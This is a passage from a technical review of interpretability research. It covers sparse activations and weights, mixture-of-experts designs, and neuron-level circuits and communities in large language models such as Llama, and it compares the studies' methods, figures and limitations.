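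Korznikov and colleagues propose training a larger sparse model next. Their formula gives limited guidance on how it would perform, because all 35 models have five layers, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and the same training text. The formula has no term for model size or the difficulty of the text, so it can't predict whether sparsity would reduce performance more or less at larger scale.

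## Training larger models to be sparse

Four years before the testbed model, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried a milder form of activation sparsity in models of up to 50 billion parameters. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), they changed the feedforward layers so that neurons compete with each other. The models performed as well as unmodified ones, and most had many more readable neurons. But the improvement shrank in the largest model, and the change may have hidden some features.

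### Softmax linear units

Let $z_i = k_i \cdot x$ measure how well the residual stream matches the key of neuron $i$. In a softmax linear unit, the activation depends on the matches of all the other neurons as well:

$$a_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}.$$

The fraction is close to one for a neuron that matches far better than all the others, and close to zero for the rest. This resembles the testbed model's TopK rule, except that the weaker neurons keep small activations instead of being set to exactly zero.

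The change alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation, which shifts the activations to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard size. This normalisation has a side effect, which an example with four neurons shows.

| Matches $z$ | After the softmax linear unit | After layer normalisation |
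|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The softmax barely changes the first pattern, which uses one neuron, but shrinks the second, which uses two, to about a third of its size. The normalisation then makes both patterns equally large, so later layers can still read features that involve several weakly active neurons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the recovery in performance.

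Elhage and colleagues tested 60 neurons from each model. Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without sparse training and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the difference was smaller in the largest model. Its neurons may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or the method may work less well in deep models.

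They later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weaker ones, especially in a design that favours strong activations. The TopK rule closes the loophole in the table, but a neuron it selects may still have a second, weaker meaning.

### Setting most weights to zero

Barez and colleagues conclude from the normalisation loophole that constraining one operation may just move superposition elsewhere, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI do this by limiting how many weights can be nonzero in the attention layers and embeddings as well as the feedforward layers. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

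A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many coordinates. The constraint may also make individual coordinates meaningful, because rotating the residual stream, which is harmless in an ordinary model, would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Gao and colleagues call the coordinates channels and treat each as a unit.

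The models learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough. Training begins with a dense model, and the share of nonzero weights falls to its target over the first half of training. The procedure also keeps only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network, a far looser limit than the testbed's one neuron in 1,024.

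To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that can still perform it. The algorithm attaches an on-off switch to every unit and sets the units that are off to their average activation. It then adjusts the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the task loss and the number of units left on. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its units.

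The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. They also passed the reverse test. When Gao and colleagues set only a circuit's units to their average values and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

In their scaling experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. At a given total size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both circuits and predictions. But they have not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

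Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this inefficiency is fixable. For example, many neurons die during training. The hardware problem is harder to fix, because graphics processors multiply matrices in solid blocks and the nonzero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks, but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and that training frontier models this way is infeasible. They propose instead to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, as objects of study.

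Keeping part of the model dense may reduce the trade-off. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Jacob Drori got better results by connecting a sparse core to a dense output layer than by training a fully sparse model.

### A circuit with neurons and attention

The sparsity constraint applies to both attention and feedforward layers, so one circuit can include both. Suppose the model has to continue `print("hello` with a double quotation mark and a closing bracket.

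1. In the first feedforward layer, two neurons turn the embedding of the opening token into two signals. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark and records that a string begins here. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key. Its query at the final position is a positive constant, so the head reads mainly from the position where the string began.
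3. The head uses the second signal as its value. It copies the type to the final position, where it raises the logit of the matching closing token.

The whole circuit has 12 units and nine connections. It explains why the attention head attends to the positions it does, which the testbed's "eat" circuit does not explain. The attention score reduces to a single product of a constant and the signal that marks the start of a string, instead of thousands of terms.

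Gao and colleagues tested the constant-query simplification on all kinds of code. Replacing the real query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. With a constant query, the head therefore keeps roughly four fifths of its effect on the loss.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel marks every opening bracket. A head whose query is almost zero reads equally from all positions, so it averages these marks over the text. This average serves as the nesting depth, which a head in a later layer turns into a yes-or-no decision. Because the average gets smaller as the text gets longer, the model should fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it does. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also causes errors, as expected. Correctly predicting new errors is stronger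 evidence for this account than a good score on the examples used to find the circuit.

The researchers chose these tasks because they looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day of work. Even so, the bracket circuit is hard to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. The main components of the quotation circuit have only 41.

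### Whether the circuits describe the model

A search that tries many combinations of units may find one that performs the task without reflecting how the model does it. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on SimpleStories. The main result mostly held up, since sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. But several checks suggest that the circuits don't reflect how the models do the tasks.

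One check used a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about ten units. In that circuit, the important attention head attends equally to every position, whereas in the intact model it attends mainly to the name. Some units also changed meaning, including one that separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

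The most telling check concerned sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by ignoring Leo and choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit Mia. The intact model is right 81% of the time when both people have the same gender, so it does not rely on this shortcut alone. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

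Normalisation is again part of the explanation. A pruned model has fewer units writing to the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies the remaining contributions, and a few small ones can look sufficient. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger.

Drori stresses that these results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. He also set units to zero, which gives smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Using averages might describe the model more accurately, but it led to circuits of about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each unit's activation with values from other texts. The testbed circuits carry a similar risk, because Korznikov and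 colleagues also choose neurons by the score they report and set the others to zero.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines sparse models without pruning them. A language model writes a short account of when a given weight matters, and the researchers test the account on new text. This method explained 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones. Sparse training thus helps even by a measure that doesn't depend on circuits, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained.

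### What a sparse model reveals about a dense one

A more basic objection is that interpreting a sparse model explains only that model. Nobody uses these models in practice, and a dense model might close strings in a different way.

Gao and colleagues respond with bridges, which are learned translations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. Let $h^d_i$ and $h^s_i$ be the residual streams of the dense and the sparse model before layer $i$. At each layer, an encoder $f_i$ and a decoder $g_i$ should satisfy

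$$f_i(h^d_i) \approx h^s_i, \qquad g_i(h^s_i) \approx h^d_i.$$

The decoder is linear, and so is the encoder, except that it keeps only the largest values. Training adjusts the bridges and the sparse model together. It penalises translation errors and also runs hybrids of the two models. In some hybrids, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model finishes. The hybrid's prediction is trained to match the dense model's own. Others start with the sparse model and end with the dense one. Each hybrid switches models only once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every layer.

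The researchers first used bridges between a sparse and a dense model, each with four layers. They gave the models a string with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value it has for a single quotation mark. They then translated this change through the bridges and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment used the fact that in Python a colon follows `while True` but a new line follows `return True`. The same procedure shifted the dense model towards the colon, but less strongly.

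This shows that the dense model has a direction that carries the type of quotation mark and affects the output as expected, but not that the model finds the mark with a single key signal and a constant query. Training also rewards the sparse model for having activations that translate well, so it produces some of the agreement at each layer. A stronger test would disrupt the dense model's translation of each connection in the sparse circuit, one at a time, and check whether the behaviour fails in the same way.

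The bracket circuit also provides evidence that sparse and dense models share a mechanism. The circuit fails on long lists because it averages, and dense models of similar ability fail on them too. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. However, models can make the same errors for different reasons, so neither result establishes a shared mechanism.

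The distillation experiment on the testbed model also links a sparse layer to a dense one, but it starts from a known sparse layer. To explain an existing model, researchers have to find an unknown sparse layer, for instance by training a transcoder. The experiment makes it plausible that such a layer exists, but it doesn't show that training will find the right one.

Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by bridging the sparse and dense models on only a narrow set of texts, such as those where a model refuses requests or deceives. This would not fully explain the dense model. The alternative is to make sparse models efficient enough to use in place of dense ones, so that researchers would need to interpret only the sparse model.

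### Designs that save computation

Mixture-of-experts models are already sparse for reasons of cost. A feedforward layer of this kind has many separate blocks, called experts, and a small network that selects a few of them for each token. Its output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j \omega_j f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$ and most of the weights $\omega_j$ are zero. One can also see it as a single wide layer with most of its neurons switched off. With 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each, two of them selected, at most 2,000 of 64,000 neurons can be active, and the model doesn't have to compute the rest.

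Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that wide layers with few active neurons are easier to interpret, and they modify the mixture-of-experts layer to increase both width and sparsity. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) also aims to make a model's own neurons readable through sparse routing.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that, in toy models trained on artificial data, mixtures of experts represented features more cleanly than dense networks and reached a comparable loss. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports some evidence that neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts language models are also less polysemantic than those in dense ones. Routing alone has a limited effect, because all the neurons inside a selected expert can still be active together and share features.

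An obvious remedy is to shrink the experts. An earlier design called PEER reduced each expert to a single neuron, and Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built on it. His layer computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i\, v_i\, (u_i \cdot x),$$

where $S(x)$ is a set of eight neurons, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the input and output vectors of neuron $i$, and $g_i$ is a weight from a separate gating network. A full layer adds up several such groups. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active for any token.

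The gating network finds the best neurons without computing all of them, which the testbed model does not do. It assigns each neuron to a pair of entries from two short lists. For a million neurons, two lists of 1,000 scores are enough, so the computation needed for the search grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

Schug trained models of up to four billion parameters on general text and compared them with dense and mixture-of-experts models that used the same amount of computation. His layer lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) across four compute budgets. Surprisingly, it works best without an activation function. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding a ReLU raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. Selecting neurons apparently provides all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

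This is the best evidence so far that a model can have very few active neurons and keep its ability, but it has two gaps. First, as with sparse weights, equal computation doesn't mean equal training time, because current chips are built for dense layers. Second, Schug studied the inner workings only of a four-layer model trained on TinyStories.

There he looked at which sets of neurons are active together, rather than scoring the meaning of single neurons. Tokens with similar roles activate similar sets. For example, names form a cluster near the pronouns, and the set for "dog" resembles those for other animals. The set for "wore", however, has no meaningful neighbours. He also swapped the gating weights between sentences such as "The turtle was", where the expected word is "slow". The swaps shifted the predictions moderately, and had more effect at the noun than at the last word before the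 prediction.

The neurons may be harder to interpret than those of the testbed model. Since $u_i \cdot x$ can be negative, a selected neuron may either add or subtract its output vector, as in the gated layers of ordinary models. But the design makes tracing simpler, because once the selected neurons, attention patterns and normalisation are fixed for a given text, every remaining step is linear.

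### Extrapolating from the testbed model

Schug's result makes it more plausible that the testbed design would scale, but his layer selects neurons differently and his models have not gone through the same readability test. The direct evidence for the testbed design is still the formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 small models.

Suppose one applied it to a model with the dimensions of Muse Glimmer, treating a dense layer as one in which K equals the number of neurons. On the small models this reading works roughly, giving a factor of about 7 for the extra width that a sparse layer needs, where the observed factor is 8. For Muse Glimmer, with 19,968 neurons per layer, a version with K = 8 would need

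$$\left(\frac{19{,}968}{8}\right)^{0.015/0.038} \approx 22$$

times as many feedforward neurons to reach the same loss. At the ends of the intervals for the two exponents, the factor could be as low as 12 or as high as 63. If K grew in proportion to the residual stream, to 208, the factor would be only about 6. The small models give no basis for choosing between these cases. A larger K might also make the neurons less readable.

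The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it has no constant term and so implies that the loss falls towards zero as layers become wider. Even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. Among other designs, softmax linear units without normalisation reduced performance more in larger models, while weight-sparse models improved as they became wider. These findings are weak evidence about TopK layers, so the formula is better used to plan an experiment than to predict its result.

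A first step that takes little compute would be to score single neurons in models like Schug's larger ones, using texts from the whole range of activations. A full test would train pairs of dense and TopK models on general text at several sizes, perhaps from 100 million to three billion parameters, with multiple random seeds for each. K would stay at eight in some of the sparse models and grow with the residual stream in others. Researchers could then fit a formula that includes model size and a constant term, and use it to predict a larger model's loss before training it. They would also measure how many times wider a sparse model must be to match a dense one. The design could scale if this ratio stays near eight as models grow and the neurons remain readable at that width. If the ratio rises with each increase in size, the added width will eventually make the design impractical for large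 models.

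## Finding circuits among the existing neurons of large models

Researchers would have less need for sparse training if ordinary large models already used few neurons for each behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers of 14,336 gated neurons each, and found that about 200 neurons were enough to match verbs to their subjects. Later studies of the same model found small groups of neurons that do the same job in many different texts. So far, these groups explain only part of the computation, and only on about a tenth of ordinary text.

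### Hidden activations and layer outputs

In the agreement task, the model reads the start of a sentence and should prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The task has four types of sentence, some with a phrase or clause between the subject and the verb. The sentences come in pairs that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, so the two sentences need different verb forms. For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the circuit.

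Earlier comparisons found that SAE features give much smaller circuits than neurons do. Arora and colleagues point out that those comparisons treated the coordinates of a feedforward layer's output (a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama) as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations, the numbers $a_i$ that multiply the value vectors, which made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

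An example with four coordinates shows why. Suppose a neuron that detects plural subjects has an activation of 1 and a value vector of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the direction that favours "have" over "has" is the same vector. The neuron then adds 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 to the difference between the two logits. A circuit made of neurons needs only this neuron to keep the effect, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four coordinates. As in the residual stream, nothing in particular about training makes features line up with the coordinates of a layer's output.

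### Relevance patching

Llama has 458,752 neurons, so switching off each one in turn at every position would take too long. Researchers therefore estimate a neuron's effect from a gradient, which measures how much the score changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimate can be poor for large changes because the layers between the neuron and the score are nonlinear. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two activations. Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes through the model to compute it.

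Relevance patching needs only one. It replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on the text in question:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record all activations.
2. Treat certain quantities from this run as constants: the attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in SiLU. With that factor fixed, SiLU just multiplies its input by a number.
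3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities, as in a gated neuron.
4. Run one backward pass from the score $m$, here the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences of the pair, $x$ and $x'$:

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

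The halving prevents double counting. If a gated neuron has a gate product of 3, an input product of 2 and a fixed SiLU factor of 0.953, its activation is 0.953 × 3 × 2 = 5.7. The gradient with respect to the gate product is 0.953 × 2, which multiplied by 3 gives 5.7. The gradient with respect to the input product is 0.953 × 3, which multiplied by 2 also gives 5.7. Without halving, the two products would receive a total credit of 11.4, twice the activation. With halving, each receives 2.85, and the total is 5.7.

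Arora and colleagues then keep the neurons with the highest scores and test them in the original model, with all its nonlinear steps. If the linear approximation is bad, they get a poor circuit, and the test shows that it is poor.

Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Relevance patching closed the gap, and about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that SAEs always introduce. The SAE circuits in this comparison could include that error as an extra unit, and nobody can say what the unit means.

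To study how neurons work together, Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between them, starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. If each pair can have one connection, from the earlier neuron to the later one, there are at most 1,000 × 999 / 2, or about 500,000, connections. They report a faithfulness above 0.8 with about 100,000 connections, which they describe as 10% of the candidates. But 100,000 is 20% of 500,000, so one of the three reported figures must be wrong or very roughly rounded. Even 10%, or 50,000 connections, is far more than a person can follow, compared with nine in the weight-sparse model's quotation-mark circuit.

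### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement takes little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also examined how the chat version of Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced these steps in another model, using learned substitutes for its feedforward layers.

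This time there was no paired sentence, so the authors compared each activation with zero. They traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of it, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, leaving 257 neurons. Of these, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

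To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. Its label may be wrong, or its neurons may only register that the question is about states, which other neurons or the attention layers could also convey.

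One neuron in the "say a capital" group has a strong effect on its own. In most of 50 questions of this kind, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

The steering results are good evidence that the model represents the intermediate steps in its neurons. The 23 neurons are only a partial explanation, though, because Arora and colleagues chose them for being readable and left the other 234 unexplained. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping them in a principled way.

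### Neuron groups that recur across texts

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that repeatedly matter together and then investigate what those neurons do, rather than choosing a task first and looking for its neurons.

They ran Llama on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last position by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They recorded the five neurons with the largest absolute scores in each of the first 30 layers.

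They then built a graph linking pairs of neurons that appear together more often than chance would predict. For example, if two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, independently of each other, they should appear together on about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. To be linked, they must exceed that expected count by at least eight standard deviations, or about 250 prompts. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of neurons with many strong links among themselves. The researchers ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

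Neurons that are important together need not form a working unit, so Shilov and colleagues tested each community on another ten million prompts. They measured how far an intervention moves the model's prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the normal probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ is its probability after the intervention. If the model was certain of one word, a divergence of 0.2 means that the word's probability has fallen to 0.82, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it has fallen to 0.50.

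A community explains a set of layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests:

- Setting the community's neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7, so the community is necessary.
- Setting all the other neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at most 0.2, so the community is sufficient.
- Setting all the neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7. Without this test, any community would seem sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prediction.

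In the last two tests, the researchers leave on the model's 17 "always on" neurons, which are important on more than 20% of all prompts.

### Six neurons for "an"

One of the communities makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons in six layers between layers 2 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an".

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Mean change in the top word's probability |
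|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word's probability normally averages 0.57, so a change of 0.42 removes most of it. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model normally predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Keeping only these six and the four "always on" neurons, and turning off the other 86,006 in these layers, preserves most predictions almost exactly.

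Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. When only the six are removed, the other neurons may still promote words that fit the sentence but begin with a consonant, with nothing left to counteract this effect.

The researchers also tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They switched off every other neuron in the six layers except the "always on" ones. With all six neurons on, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them, even the neuron in layer 14 that produces most of the effect on its own, left the divergence at 0.07 or less. Removing that neuron together with the one in layer 5 raised it to 0.65, and also removing one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that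 copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

This example suits the method particularly well because the model makes its prediction at the word "an", so attention doesn't have to bring the neurons information about that word. The result also applies to only six of the 32 layers. The other 26 ran normally, and some of them must help to choose "essential" among all the words that begin with a vowel.

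### How much of ordinary text the communities explain

On 10.3% of the test prompts, at least one community passes all three tests in at least one layer. The communities may not fully explain these predictions, because most of the computation may happen in the other 31 layers. A single community passes in at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts, and in at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Even a community that passes in 12 layers leaves the other 20 layers and all the attention heads unexplained.

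Some communities could pass by luck, because their neurons are often important. To estimate this effect, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and distribution over layers. In a run with a million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of the test prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The real communities explain much more than chance would, but the 10.3% figure probably includes some accidental successes.

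A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by function. Common phrases such as "each other" account for 42% of them, and another 20% mainly lower the probability of a particular word. Grammar accounts for only 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts they explain. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, account for about 4% of the communities and 3% of the prompts. Most of the known communities therefore have simple functions, much like the neurons of the testbed model.

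### Neurons that add

Llama also uses small groups of neurons for more complex tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does not move six steps around a circle, although it represents the months as points on one.

The evidence comes from copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. Feucht and colleagues found that a small subspace of the residual stream at layer 18 carries the result of the calculation. When they copied its content from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions on its own. When they copied from the question about August into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114,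 but never a month. The model often adds correctly even when it gives the wrong month. For questions it gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of attempts.

The model stores the sum as positions on several circles. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ is at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. For example, 14 is at 144° on the circle with period 10, 288° on the one with period 5, and 0° on the one with period 2. These periods suit decimal numbers, not the 12 months or the seven days of the week. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that produce these positions for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons form clusters, each computing the sum for a circle of a different period.

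The researchers could change the model's answers by setting positions on the circles directly, but only by making the signal ten times stronger than normal. This suggests that later layers also use information other than the circles.

### Whether a neuron has one job

An addition neuron performs the same operation on dates, clock times and sums, but someone reading a list of the texts that activate it might conclude that it is polysemantic. Several researchers argued in late 2026 that much apparent polysemanticity is of this kind.

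In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from one concept into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A gated neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

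In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project. Most of the increase must therefore come from better tools or looser criteria. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criteria are too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single concept.

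In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests that depend less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that cause them and the neurons that use them. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a vague description may be enough to exclude text on an unrelated topic.

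In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token. Switching a neuron off makes the language model's predictions worse, and using the predicted activations instead undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This test covered only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that weak activations matter little. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

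Another approach is to look at what neurons output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning overall, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts.

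These results are hard to reconcile with the compression experiment on the testbed model, where single neurons of the narrow layer mixed unrelated patterns. According to Cammarata, a network with too few neurons uses broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of one for each type, rather than mixing unrelated things. He bases this on image models he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. The difference may arise because the narrow layer in the testbed experiment had to reproduce the outputs of a sparse layer and could not learn broader concepts of its own. The dense testbed models did not have this constraint, so examining their neurons by what they write would be a fair test of Cammarata's view. Their low readability scores count against it, but those scores are based on descriptions of what activates a neuron, not what it writes.

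### Comparing circuit sizes

Korznikov and colleagues needed a median of 12 neurons to explain a prediction of the testbed model, while Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for agreement in Llama. Each count is between 0.03% and 0.05% of the neurons in its model. The studies measured different things, so neither the counts nor the percentages show whether circuits grow with the model.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues |
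|---|---|---|---|
| What a circuit explains | One prompt | Many sentences of one type | Any prompt on which it passes the tests |
| Value of neurons that are off | Zero | Average | Zero |
| Score | Probability of one word | Difference between two logits | Divergence over all words |
| A neuron active at three positions | Counts once | Counts three times | Counts once, at the last position |
| Layers tested | All | All | Only some |
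| Typical size | 12 | About 200 | Often fewer than ten |

A circuit for a single prompt should be smaller than one for a whole task, because it can leave out neurons that matter only for other subjects and verbs. Counting positions separately makes the Llama circuits look even larger.

The faithfulness scores also differ, because the testbed study uses a ratio of probabilities rather than the logit difference. Suppose a model has to choose between two words and the logit of the right one is higher by 4, which gives it a probability of 0.98. If a circuit preserves only half of this difference, the probability is still 0.88. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.90 by the ratio of probabilities but only 0.50 by the logit difference, assuming that the difference is zero when all neurons are off. In this example, a circuit needs to preserve just 66% of the logit difference to reach a faithfulness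 of 0.95 on the testbed study's scale. Scoring by probabilities therefore also makes the testbed circuits smaller.

It's less clear whether setting neurons to zero or to their average gives smaller circuits. The average preserves whatever the sentences of a task have in common, such as the prediction of a verb, so the circuit has to account for less and should be smaller. But in the weight-sparse models trained on simple stories, setting units to zero gave smaller circuits.

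A proper comparison would apply the same procedure to each model. The testbed model can probably handle simple agreement, as in "The dogs near the tree", after which "were" should be more likely than "was". Researchers could run relevance patching with averages and logit differences on such sentences in the testbed model, a dense model of equal loss, and Llama.

Until then, the best evidence on how the number of neurons changes with model size comes from a different kind of measurement. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test by Tigges and colleagues on 23 models. It measured how many of its most active neurons each model must keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

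| Dense models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
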